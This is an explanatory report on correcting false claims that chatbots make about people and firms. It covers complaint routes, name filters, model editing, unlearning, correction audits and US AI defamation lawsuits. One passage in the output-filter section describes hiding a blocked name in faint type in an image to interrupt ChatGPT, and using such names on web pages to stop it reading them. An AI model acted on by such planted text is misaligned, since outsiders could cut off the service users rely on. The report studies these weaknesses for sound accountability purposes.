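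## Correcting or suppressing a false claim

A person or company that finds a false claim in a chatbot's answer can report it to the provider and try to correct the web pages that the claim came from, but only the provider can change the model or its filters.

### Reporting the claim

The main providers all accept complaints, but they ask for different evidence.

- OpenAI takes requests through its Privacy Portal, whether or not the person has a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks for links to the chats, the personal details that appeared, precise reasons why they are wrong, and proof of identity.
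- Anthropic asks for a name and email address, the prompt, a screenshot or description of Claude's answer, and any web addresses in it. Anthropic's *Model training notice* promises "a reasonable effort" to correct false personal data but warns that this may not be technically possible. Where European or UK data-protection law applies, the company replies within a month, or up to three months for complex requests.
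- xAI makes almost the same promise in the European addendum to its privacy policy.
- Google has separate routes for its two products. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that some privacy laws let people ask for a correction of inaccurate personal data in Gemini's answers, through the Help Centre or the "Report legal issue" option below the answer. For an AI Overview, Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* offers a thumbs-down button and a "Report a problem" form, and promises no reply.
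- Microsoft's operations teams review feedback that users submit inside Copilot, according to Microsoft (2026), which describes no separate form for people named in answers. Microsoft's *Privacy support and requests* has a general form that people without an account can use.
- Meta has a form for people worried about personal information in an AI response. All About Cookies' *How to Opt Out of Meta AI Training* advises attaching the prompts and screenshots. Users can also report a source or link that Meta AI used, through a form that Meta provides.

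None of these companies guarantees that a false claim will stop appearing. OpenAI's form is also a request for removal, so if it succeeds, ChatGPT may say nothing on the subject. The company weighs accuracy against the public interest and the person's role in public life, and it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". Its page gives a court decision as an example of a source that can settle a dispute. A person whom ChatGPT has confused with a criminal could send the judgment that names the real defendant. If ChatGPT invented the accusation, no such judgment exists, and a criminal-record certificate may be the closest substitute.

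Companies have fewer options because data-protection rights belong to people. A firm can use the feedback buttons and Google's legal report. MarTech's *Time to check your phone numbers in AI Overviews* (2025) suggests only one other step for a business with the wrong telephone number in an AI Overview, which is to post in Google's help forum for business listings and hope that a volunteer passes the problem to staff.

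### Output filters

The fastest way for a provider to suppress a claim is an output filter, which blocks certain text but leaves the model unchanged. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it broke off any chat containing the name David Mayer. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. Users on Reddit and social media helped show that the error also affected the names of the Australian whistleblower Brian Hood, the Italian data-protection expert Guido Scorza, and a David Faber.

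Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API or its testing site for developers. The model could still write about these people, so the block had to be in the ChatGPT product. Such a filter doesn't protect anyone from false claims in other apps built on the same model.

Ars Technica traced the practice to Hood, who had threatened to sue over the false claim that he went to prison for bribery. In April 2023, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline. Turley had written about ChatGPT's invented harassment accusation, and Scorza had explained how to use European law to demand deletion. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* objected that most of this was speculation. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that OpenAI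 had not disputed his account.

His explanation fits Hood well and probably Turley and Scorza, but not everyone on the list. Zittrain had made no complaint and did not know why ChatGPT blocked his name. Nobody had a good explanation for Faber. ChatGPT did not block the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI. OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block within days.

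A name filter reliably blocks the false claim in the product it covers, but it also blocks every true statement about the person. *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies* quotes Turley's complaint that OpenAI had fixed the problem "not by erasing the error but erasing the individuals in question". Magnussen and Böhme object to the block on Martin Bernklau's name for the same reason, and they suspect that operators choose such quick fixes hoping to avoid accountability.

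The filter matches only the text of a name, so it also affects other people called David Mayer. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil of that name. The block also gave third parties a way to interrupt ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, stopped a chat by hiding "David Mayer" in faint type in an image of a mathematics problem. A website owner could perhaps keep ChatGPT from reading a page by adding a blocked name to it.

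A narrower filter could block a name only when it appears near certain words, such as "Hood" near "bribery". This would leave most facts about Hood available but block the most important one, that he exposed a bribery scandal. It would also miss an answer that called him a former prisoner without mentioning bribery. To avoid both errors, the filter would have to identify what each sentence claims about Hood, a task at which judge models still make many mistakes.

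### Correcting the sources

When a search-backed answer repeats a false claim from a web page, correcting the page can fix the answer without any change to the model. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) explains that AI Overviews work with Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, and that top web results should support the information they present. Copilot also bases many answers on high-ranking pages. Once the search engine has crawled the corrected page, the next answer can use it.

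The steps depend on who controls the page:

- The owner of a page can correct it and ask Google to read it again, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Troubleshooting On Blocking Content From AI Mode & AI Overviews* notes. An owner who can't correct a page at once can keep its text out of AI Overviews with a "nosnippet" tag, or keep the page out of search altogether with "noindex", two of the controls listed in TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews Legal Risks Raise New Enterprise Governance Questions*.
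- A newspaper may update an old report, remove the name or take the article down. Search Engine Journal's *How to remove negative content from Google before AI answers cite it* mentions programmes at The Boston Globe and Cleveland.com that consider such requests. It warns that a dozen partner sites may carry copies of one article, and each copy can still supply the false claim.
- Wikipedia discourages people from editing articles about themselves or their employers. They can propose the change on the article's talk page instead, with a published source that supports it.
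- A company can file a correction with the company register, then check the commercial directories that copy the register's data. For business details in Microsoft's search engine, Microsoft's *How to report a concern or contact Bing* points to a separate service, Bing Places.

If the publisher refuses, Europeans can ask a search engine to stop showing a page in searches for their name. Google receives such requests for about 47,000 web addresses a month, 84% of them from private individuals, according to figures that Staufer cites. Google approves 3% to 34% of requests in categories such as professional information and wrongdoing, and 48% to 97% in more sensitive ones such as home addresses. The page stays online, so another search engine or a chatbot can still find it.

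Correcting sources does not help when every page is accurate but the product combines them wrongly. Search Engine Land's *Doctor: Google's AI Overview made up career-damaging claims about me* describes a doctor named Hope who had a YouTube channel called "Sick Notes" and had not posted for months. Another doctor was involved in a real scandal over sick notes. Hope believes that Google's AI combined these facts into a false story about him. He had no false page to correct. Someone in his position can publish a page that distinguishes the two people by middle name, employer or location, but cannot make the product use it.

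The model changes much more slowly. Its training has ended, so a correction made today can only reach a later model trained on newer text. Even then, uncorrected copies that remain online may outnumber the corrected version. A product may therefore still give the false answer when it doesn't search, even if it gives the right one when it does.

### Editing the model

Researchers have tried to correct a single fact inside a trained model without training it again. The best-known early method is ROME, short for rank-one model editing, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). It treats part of one layer as a memory that takes in a list of numbers representing a name, called a key, and puts out a list representing what the model associates with it, called a value. To change the association, ROME replaces the layer's weights W with

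W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

- W is the table of numbers that turns keys into values.
- k* is the key for the name, taken at its last token and averaged over several contexts.
- v* is the value that makes the model produce the new fact. ROME finds it by trial and adjustment.
- C summarizes which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs them as little as possible.
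- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse of a matrix.

The addition is "rank-one" because it consists of one column multiplied by one row. Feeding k* into the new layer gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output moves by the same amount multiplied by

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

This fraction is 1 for the edited name and should be close to 0 for an unrelated one. But a namesake's key may be almost the same, making the fraction close to 1, so a correction for one John Smith could give the same new fact to every other John Smith. The models that ROME edits read from left to right, so only words before the name can make the keys differ. In "John Smith, the Leeds builder", the town comes after the name and can't affect the key.

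ROME also needs a new fact to insert. That is easy for a wrong birthplace, but an invented conviction has no true counterpart. Someone editing the model would have to choose a substitute, such as "none", and hope that the model handles it sensibly in every sentence.

Later tests have been discouraging. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods on facts the models had actually got wrong. Methods that corrected the answer to the original question often did little to improve answers to reworded versions, and sometimes made them worse. Answers that required reasoning from the corrected fact also improved little or not at all. The method that handled rewording best put the correct fact in the prompt without changing the model, much as retrieval does.

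*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. Many earlier tests gave the model the correct answer word by word and checked only whether it predicted each next word. In real use, a chatbot must write the whole answer itself. When the researchers made edits one after another, the methods failed badly by 1,000 edits. A provider that received correction requests as often as Google receives delisting requests would reach that number on the first day.

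These experiments used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they do not show what a large developer could achieve with its own tools. None of the providers promises this kind of edit on its pages.

### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on particular data. Retraining without the data would do this exactly, but it is too expensive to repeat for each request, so most methods adjust the trained model. Some train it to give the unwanted text a lower probability, some train it to prefer another response, and others alter its internal numbers or output probabilities.

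Removing a false association does not teach the model the correct one. If a model describes Hood as a convicted briber, weakening the link between his name and bribery may also remove its knowledge that he exposed the scandal. The next person who asks about him may get a refusal or a new false claim, depending on how readily the model guesses. If the model invented the accusation, no training document contains it, so the developer has nothing obvious to delete. Staufer points out that unlearning methods need a defined set of data to forget, while people who complain know only what the chatbot told them. Attackers can sometimes recover supposedly forgotten information by prompting the model in unusual ways or training it a little further.

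In November 2026, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven methods and proposed a way for a provider to produce evidence of deletion. Their main benchmark, TOFU, trains a model on facts about invented authors and then asks it to forget some of them. They judged each method on four criteria:

| Criterion | Passed | Partly passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
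| The model forgets the requested facts | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| It keeps the other facts | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Its answers do not reveal that a deletion took place | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| The provider can show that the deletion took place | 8 | 0 | 3 |

No method met all four criteria. Ten failed to keep the other facts, which is a serious problem for someone who wants to remove one false claim and keep the rest of their biography accurate. The third criterion matters because an odd answer can reveal that somebody asked for a deletion. Similarly, when ChatGPT blocked certain names, the public guessed who had complained.

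For the evidence of deletion, Tiwary and colleagues compare the original model with the altered one. For each token in a response, they subtract the logarithm of its probability in the altered model from the logarithm in the original, then average the results:

G = average of [log p(original) − log p(altered)]

If G is large for the deleted facts and near zero for everything else, the model changed only where it should. The first stage of their proposal, GapWiden, trains the altered model further until G reaches 6 for the deleted facts. At that point, the original model typically assigns each token about 400 times the probability that the altered model does.

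The second stage, GapVeil, uses both models to answer questions. The original model writes a draft, and the system calculates G for it. If G is too high, the system rejects the draft, bans its content words and tries again. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the full procedure raised the average scores for forgetting and for keeping other facts from about 0.75 to 0.90, where 1 is best. Knowledge of the other facts was still worse than in a model retrained without the deleted data.

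This makes GapVeil closer to a sophisticated output filter than to deletion, because the original model still writes the drafts and retains everything it learned. The evidence also comes from the provider. Neither the person who requested the deletion nor an outside auditor could calculate G to verify the result without access to both models. The facts in TOFU were part of the training data, so the benchmark does not test whether a claim that a model made up can be removed.

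### Training a model to decline

Developers can also reduce false claims about everyone at once by training models to decline when they are unsure. When OpenAI announced Kalai and colleagues' paper in September 2025, it compared two of its small models on the SimpleQA benchmark:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

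The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers as the older one and almost as many right ones, but it left half the questions unanswered. The models also differ in ways other than their training to decline questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training.

Kalai and colleagues' safeguard of asking twice removes some right answers along with wrong ones, in a ratio that varies between models. Gemini 3 Pro lost one right answer for every 1.9 wrong ones it avoided, while GPT-5 lost one for every 4.3. The safeguard left between 30% and 49% of questions unanswered, depending on the model.

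For a private person, a refusal is usually much less harmful than an invented crime. A refusal may do more harm to a small business, because a customer who asks what the business sells may turn to a competitor that the chatbot can describe. Training a model to decline when unsure also does little to prevent errors it makes consistently. For example, a model that has learned to connect a well-known reporter with the crimes he covered may assign high confidence to the false claim that he committed them.

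### Checking whether a correction worked

A provider may fix the answer to the exact question in a complaint but miss other wordings of it. After The Guardian reported on misleading medical answers, Google removed the AI Overviews for particular searches about liver tests, but differently worded searches still produced them for a while, according to ContentGrip's *Google removes AI Overviews on medical queries*. Checks on a fix therefore have to cover much more than the original question.

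Suppose a chatbot has described Brackwater Joinery, the invented firm that reported a fraud, as the company convicted of it. Brackwater's auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Before sending the complaint, ask the original question at least 50 times in new chats and record how often the false claim appears. After the correction, ask it the same number of times with the same settings.
2. Ask in other words, including "Has Brackwater ever been in court?", "Is Brackwater trustworthy?" and "Why was Brackwater convicted?" Repeat the questions with web search on and off where the product allows it.
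3. Ask in the other languages that customers and journalists use.
4. Ask about firms with similar names. A filter may have blocked them, and an edit may have given them Brackwater's facts.
5. Ask for true facts that should remain, such as the founder, the address and Brackwater's part in reporting the fraud. Ask also about the company that the court really convicted, since a crude correction may have cleared it too.
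6. Ask about a few unrelated firms for which the product also made false claims but nobody requested a correction. If those claims disappear at the same time, a general update is a likelier cause than the complaint.
7. Repeat the whole set after a few days, after each announced model update, and every few months in between.

The auditor should sort the answers into those that repeat the false claim, give the right account, decline, break off with an error, or contain a new false claim. If the product used to accuse Brackwater in 20% of answers and now declines every question about it, the provider has suppressed the accusation without correcting it.

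If 50 independent answers contain no accusation, the model could still make one in as many as 5.8% of its answers, at the 95% confidence level, so a serious accusation justifies more repeats. Spreading them over several days can catch a false claim that returns, as the accusations against Bernklau did.

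## Defamation claims in United States courts

If a provider leaves a false claim in place, the person or company it concerns can sue for defamation. Sergii Grybniak filed two lawsuits in 2026, which The Volokh Conspiracy counted as the eighth and ninth in US courts over AI output. None of the suits described here has led to an award of damages. But in July and September 2026, two judges refused to dismiss claims against Google. Both sides therefore now need evidence of who read the false answers and what Google's employees knew about them.

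### What a plaintiff has to prove

In libel law, publication means that a false and damaging statement of fact reached someone other than its subject, as the Dallas Bar Association's *Headnotes* (2026) explains. One such reader is enough, but if a chatbot accuses a man of fraud and only he sees the accusation, he has no case, however often the chatbot repeats it.

The plaintiff must also show that the statement refers to them and that it injured them. Delaware and some other states do not require proof of financial loss for certain serious accusations, a rule called defamation per se. Tennessee has no such rule, but accepts humiliation or emotional distress as an injury.

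The hardest element to prove is usually fault, and the standard depends on who is suing. A private person generally has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A public official or public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The US Supreme Court set that rule in 1964 to protect free speech. The rule requires "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard of proof than most civil claims require. Some people count as public figures only on the subject that made them prominent. A gun-rights broadcaster, for example, may be a public figure for statements about gun-rights groups but a private person for statements about his divorce.

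When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Lawyers can question a newspaper's reporter and editor about a story, but nobody at Google or OpenAI reads a model's answer before the user does.

### Whether Section 230 covers text that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, shields online services from liability for "information provided by another information content provider". Someone defamed in a restaurant review can therefore sue the reviewer, but normally not the website that hosts the review. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the dispute over AI output is about who created the words.

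Eugene Volokh's 2023 article *Large Libel Models?* argues that when a model invents an accusation, such as an embezzlement charge, the accusation comes from the AI company and not a third party, because the company's own program composed the text. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026) also holds that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

The precedent most favorable to developers involves older search technology. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google result showed an extract that ran the end of one court case, about indecency with a minor, into the name of a man from the next case on the page. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because another website had supplied the text and Google's software had only trimmed it. A developer could argue that a model also just processes other people's words. But the extract in *O'Kroley* reproduced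 its source, whereas an AI Overview writes new sentences, which may be the only place the false claim appears.

The defence should therefore be strongest when a product faithfully repeats a false web page and weakest when no page contains the claim. An auditor who has saved the cited pages can tell these cases apart.

No ruling has settled whether Section 230 protects the AI companies in these cases. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, an advertising case in which a court let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. That decision binds no other court. Google did not invoke Section 230 in its motion to dismiss the Starbuck suit, and the Georgia court that ruled for OpenAI did so on other grounds.

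### Liability after a warning

Volokh's article also proposes a way to find fault when no human wrote the statement. A program has no beliefs about whether a sentence is true, so it cannot act with actual malice. But once someone shows the company that a particular claim is false, its employees know about the error. If they could block the claim but let the product keep producing it, Volokh argues, a court could find that they acted knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. He also doubts that a general disclaimer protects the company, since a newspaper could not escape liability for printing an invented crime by warning readers that its stories may contain mistakes. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) applies the point about knowledge to Starbuck's suit, where it matters whether false statements continued after Google heard about them.

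The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Can AI Defame?* sets out two arguments for the defence. The first is that hallucinations do not result from human choice, so they cannot meet a test of intent. The second is that no reasonable reader would take the output as a statement of fact, because the technology is experimental and standard guidance tells people to verify what it produces, and disclaimers strengthen this argument.

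The first of these arguments works well for a false answer that nobody could have foreseen. It is weaker once a company has received a complaint, but a developer can still reply that each answer is new text, so knowing that last month's answer was false does not mean knowing that tomorrow's will be. Output filters are also crude, as the blocked names in ChatGPT showed. How much a company could have done after a warning is therefore partly a technical question, and courts have heard little evidence on it.

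### Walters v. OpenAI

The first of these lawsuits to reach a judgment concerned Mark Walters, the radio host whom ChatGPT described as an embezzler. In 2023 a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Quinn Emanuel, the replies included warnings that ChatGPT could not open the linked document and that the case was more recent than its training data. Riehl kept asking and eventually got a summary in which Walters was accused of defrauding the foundation. He had the real document and established within about ninety minutes that the summary was false.

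Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, as the ABA Journal reported. She granted summary judgment, which means that the two sides had already exchanged evidence and that she saw no need for a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, counts three independent grounds:

1. **The answer did not convey facts.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it as a factual report. He had seen ChatGPT produce "flat-out fictional responses" before, had accepted terms that warned of errors, and had received warnings during the chat itself. He also did not believe the accusation.
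2. **Walters had not proved fault**, under either the negligence standard or the actual-malice standard.
3. **He had no damages to recover.** Riehl never republished the claim, and Walters testified that it had done him no actual harm, as the law firm Benesch notes.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a product that it knew would make false statements. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the judge rejected this argument because accepting it would have made OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been. She also counted OpenAI's many warnings about hallucinations as evidence of care.

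The judge held that Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove actual malice. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her as relying on the size of Walters's radio audience, which he put at 1.2 million for each 15-minute segment. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had "gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination", and Walters did not try to rebut that testimony. He also produced no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

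The first ground depends heavily on one unusually well-informed reader. Someone who looks up a neighbour has no court filing to check the answer against and may never have seen a chatbot invent anything. The reasoning on negligence would apply much more widely, to any suit that rests only on the fact that chatbots make mistakes. An audit that found false claims in 3% of a product's answers would not have helped Walters on negligence.

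Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, and a private plaintiff could use that comparison to argue that a careful developer would have come closer to the lowest rate. Walters did not rebut OpenAI's expert, so the judge did not have to weigh such evidence. The decision also comes from a single state trial court, and other courts are free to reject it.

### Starbuck's suits against Meta and Google

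Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued two developers. He told Fortune that he discovered the first false claims in August 2024, while campaigning against Harley-Davidson, when a dealership unhappy with him posted a screenshot of an answer from Meta's AI. He sued Meta in April 2025 over the Capitol riot claim and others, and the case settled that August (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*). The screenshot would have been strong evidence of publication, since it showed that somebody else had received an answer and used it against him.

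Starbuck's suit against Google, filed in Delaware on 22 October 2025, is larger, but its evidence of publication is less clear. It lists 22 outputs from Google's AI products, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. He alleges that all the outputs were invented, along with the sources they cited. Google has not contended that any of the outputs is true.

| Subject of the output | Number | Example |
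|---|---|---|
| Sexual assault or misconduct | 9 | At least eight women had accused him |
| Abuse, neglect, stalking or harassment | 4 | He had abused several women, including an ex-wife who does not exist |
| A conviction or criminal record | 4 | He shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment |
| The Capitol riot | 4 | He took part in it |
| Military service | 1 | He falsely claimed to have served |

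Starbuck says that Google had plenty of warning:

- On 13 December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had falsely tied him to a white supremacist. He tagged the company and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day.
- On 22 February 2024 he posted again and tagged a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then followed his account. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had handed in her resignation.
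- On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent letters that reached Google's legal department. The first five outputs on his list came two days after the second letter.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and on 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused. A motion to dismiss comes before the two sides exchange evidence. The judge assumes, without deciding, that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a valid claim. In Delaware, the plaintiff's success need only be "reasonably conceivable", which the state's courts treat as close to possible. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, which is more than possible but less than probable.

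This low standard was decisive on nearly every point. On the element of publication, Google objected that Starbuck had not identified who received the outputs or in what circumstances. He had mentioned his children, his colleagues and two strangers who approached him in 2025, one of whom seemed to believe that he had joined the riot. He also relied on a statement by Google's AI that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams held that a general description of recipients was enough, and that a plaintiff in a mass-publication case cannot be expected to describe how each of thousands or millions of readers came across a statement.

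The 2,843,917 users had supposedly received something false about Starbuck, but not necessarily any of the 22 outputs. Adams inferred that at least some of them had received one, because at this stage she had to draw every reasonable inference in his favour. Starbuck will still have to prove that they did. His lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two strangers would eventually have to give their names and testify.

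Google cited *Walters* to argue that nobody could reasonably have believed the outputs. Adams replied that Delaware does not require proof that a recipient believed a statement, only that a recipient would understand it as defamatory. She also noted that the Georgia judge had ruled after seeing evidence about a particular reader and particular warnings. Starbuck's complaint did not include Google's disclaimers, so Adams declined to assume what they said or who had seen them.

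For the purposes of the motion, both sides accepted that Starbuck is a public figure, so he had to allege actual malice. The letters to the legal department mattered most on this point, although neither side had given them to the court. Adams found it possible that the letters identified the same accusations, that they reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and that those people did nothing. Because the letters predate all 22 outputs, they can at most have described earlier versions of the accusations. They will be much weaker evidence if they concern other claims or contain only general complaints.

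Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no precedent requiring a complaint to include this. The question will be harder to avoid at trial, because employees who tried and failed to stop the accusations would seem much less culpable than employees who ignored them.

She gave some weight to the allegation that the AI had invented its sources, because courts have treated fabrication as a sign of malice. That inference makes sense for a reporter, who knows when he has made something up, but a source invented by a model does not show that any employee knew it was fake.

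Finally, Google argued that Tennessee law should apply because Starbuck lives there, and that he had not identified specific damage to his reputation. Adams did not decide which state's law applied. She concluded that Starbuck had sufficiently alleged emotional distress even under Tennessee law by describing his fears that somebody might attack him or his family.

The ruling does not establish that a chatbot can commit libel. Google assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams said she was taking no position on the matter. Claims Journal (2026) wrote that she "punted" on the novel issues.

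### What a chatbot's admission is worth

Two of Starbuck's allegations come from the chatbot's own output. One is the figure of 2,843,917 users, and the other is a response attributing the AI's false statements to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the AI on these two points while also claiming that it constantly produced falsehoods about him. Google also suggested that manipulative questions had produced the answers.

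Adams would not rule out the AI's admissions. She thought it possible that the AI kept track of its users, could examine its own programming, and had reported both accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but declined to disregard it before the two sides had exchanged evidence. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026), by Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also describes this theory for proving actual malice as "sensational."

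The admissions are very weak evidence. A model has no count of the people who asked about Starbuck unless the product gives it access to usage records, and it can generate an exact seven-digit number as easily as an exact birthday. It also has no general ability to read its developer's motives from its own weights. A user who asks a chatbot why its makers set out to harm him is assuming that they did, and Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models often go along with such assumptions.

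An auditor could show how unreliable the number is by asking the same question in twenty new chats and checking whether the count stays the same. The auditor could then ask how many users received false information about a person who does not exist. If the product gives a precise count for the invented person, there is no reason to trust its count for Starbuck.

The one exception is that a model can sometimes reproduce the hidden instructions that a product places before each chat. If those instructions included an order to disparage somebody, the model's account could be accurate. Even then, the proof would be the instructions themselves, which Google would have to hand over. Google's logs could also show how many people asked about Starbuck and what they read.

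### Keene v. Google

James Keene's case concerns a search summary, which people reach differently from a chatbot. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and was sentenced to ten years. He then went undercover in prison for the FBI to gather evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon. His memoir became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) describes the four AI Overviews from May and June 2025 that Jimmy Keene first sued over. Three appeared for the search "Jimmy Keene net worth". One described him as serving a life sentence, another as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and the third as having a conviction for drug trafficking. The fourth, for "Is Jimmy Keene still alive", placed him in prison for life in Butner, North Carolina. All four linked to a Wikipedia page that did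 not contain the false statements. The product had probably attached Hall's story to Keene, who had informed on him, much as Copilot attached other people's crimes to Martin Bernklau.

On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois let the claim proceed on the two Overviews about a life sentence and, with a procedural complication, on the one about Butner. He did not let it proceed on the drug-trafficking statement, which was close to Keene's guilty plea.

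Google had argued that users would not take an Overview as fact because every Overview carries a warning that AI "may include mistakes". It repeated this argument in a January brief reported by Mealey's (2026). Durkin declined to consider the warning yet. It did not appear in Keene's exhibits, and Keene's lawyer said test searches had not shown one. Google also argued that users could check the linked page. Durkin answered that many ordinary users would have no reason to, and that a citation makes a summary look more reliable.

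He found *Walters* unhelpful for the same reason. Riehl had used a chatbot for work and saw repeated signs that it was unreliable. Someone who types a name into Google wants facts, and Google describes its search engine as a way to find "relevant and reliable information". If other judges agree, disclaimers will protect developers less in search than in chat. Durkin also ruled under the more demanding federal standard, which makes his decision a more serious setback for Google than the Delaware ruling.

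Keene still has to prove actual malice, because the court treats him as a limited public figure. His amended complaint of 14 October 2026 is mostly an attempt to do this. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) lists the new outputs:

| Date in 2026 | What the AI Overview said, according to Keene |
|---|---|
| 15 June | He is serving life without parole in Butner |
| 8 July | He was a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
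| 27 September | He is a "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
| 28 September | His ten-year sentence was for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

Keene says he complained to Google three times in 2025, and that Google privately apologized and blamed an unknown error in its AI. If so, somebody at the company knew about particular false statements. Of the four outputs, the Butner one helps Keene most, because it is almost identical to a statement in the lawsuit he had filed a year earlier. The other three make different claims, so Google can argue that the earlier complaints gave it no knowledge of them. The weapons claims are easier to disprove than "kingpin", which exaggerates a real conviction, because Keene says he never faced a weapons charge.

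His complaint seeks at least $2.5 million on its first page but "$250.000.000" in general damages in a later paragraph, apparently $250 million with full stops in place of commas. Google had not filed a response by mid-October.

### Wolf River Electric and Grybniak

The best test of negligence may be a suit against Google by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company whose legal name is LTL LED, and four of its officers. They filed it in state court in March 2025. An AI Overview had mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general, which was real but was against other solar companies, according to Mealey's *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025). Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that, going by the exhibits, some AI Overviews also named all four officers.

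Google moved the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to Minnesota's courts because Google had missed a key deadline, as Reason's *Large Libel Models* notes. That ruling decided only which court should hear the dispute. A regional installer is much less likely than a national activist to count as a public figure. If the court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, the company could win by proving that Google was careless, without showing that anyone at Google knew the summary was false.

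Commercial harm can also be easier to document than damage to a person's reputation. If a customer cancels a contract by email and cites the AI Overview, that email is evidence that the customer saw the statement, believed it, and took their business away because of it.

Grybniak's suits against Google and X are closer to ordinary libel cases because the AI output overstated the contents of real documents. People often bring such claims against newspapers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. Grybniak says the output continued after he reported the errors. However, US libel law tolerates small inaccuracies if the substance of a statement is true. The Securities and Exchange Commission did accuse him of fraud, and he accepted a $100,000 penalty and an injunction. The outcome may therefore depend on how much worse an ordinary reader would think of him for a court's finding of fraud than for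 an accusation of it.

### Audit records as evidence

Benesch advises plaintiffs to show that other people saw the false statement, believed it and acted on it, and to document repeated outputs and prior warnings. An audit can supply some of this evidence, mostly about the product and much less about readers and employees.

| Issue | What an audit can show | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
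| Falsity | The exact claim, set against a court docket or company register | Certified copies of those records |
| Publication | How often ordinary questions produce the claim | Readers who saw it, or the company's logs |
| Belief in the statement | Whether a warning or citation appeared, and where | Testimony from readers |
| Notice | Whether the claim continued after a dated complaint | Proof of who received the complaint and what it said |
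| Negligence | Error rates compared with similar products | Evidence of the precautions the company took or rejected |
| Actual malice | Repetition that employees could have noticed | Internal messages, complaint records and testimony |
| Damages | Little | Cancelled orders, withdrawn invitations, accounts, medical records |

An answer that only the plaintiff or his own auditor has seen is poor evidence of publication, but an auditor's results can help estimate how many other people received the claim. Suppose a neutral question produces the accusation in 2% of answers, and the company's logs show that 500 people asked something equivalent. The expected number who saw it is 0.02 × 500 = 10, and if the answers are independent, the chance that nobody did is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. Without the logs, the 2% rate shows only that the product can produce the accusation.

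Courts presume that somebody read an article in a widely circulated newspaper, according to a case cited by Adams. Every copy of the article carries the same words, whereas a chatbot's answers about the same person can range from accusation to praise. A court would therefore have better grounds to presume that somebody read a chatbot's claim if it appears in nine answers out of ten than if it appeared once in a thousand.

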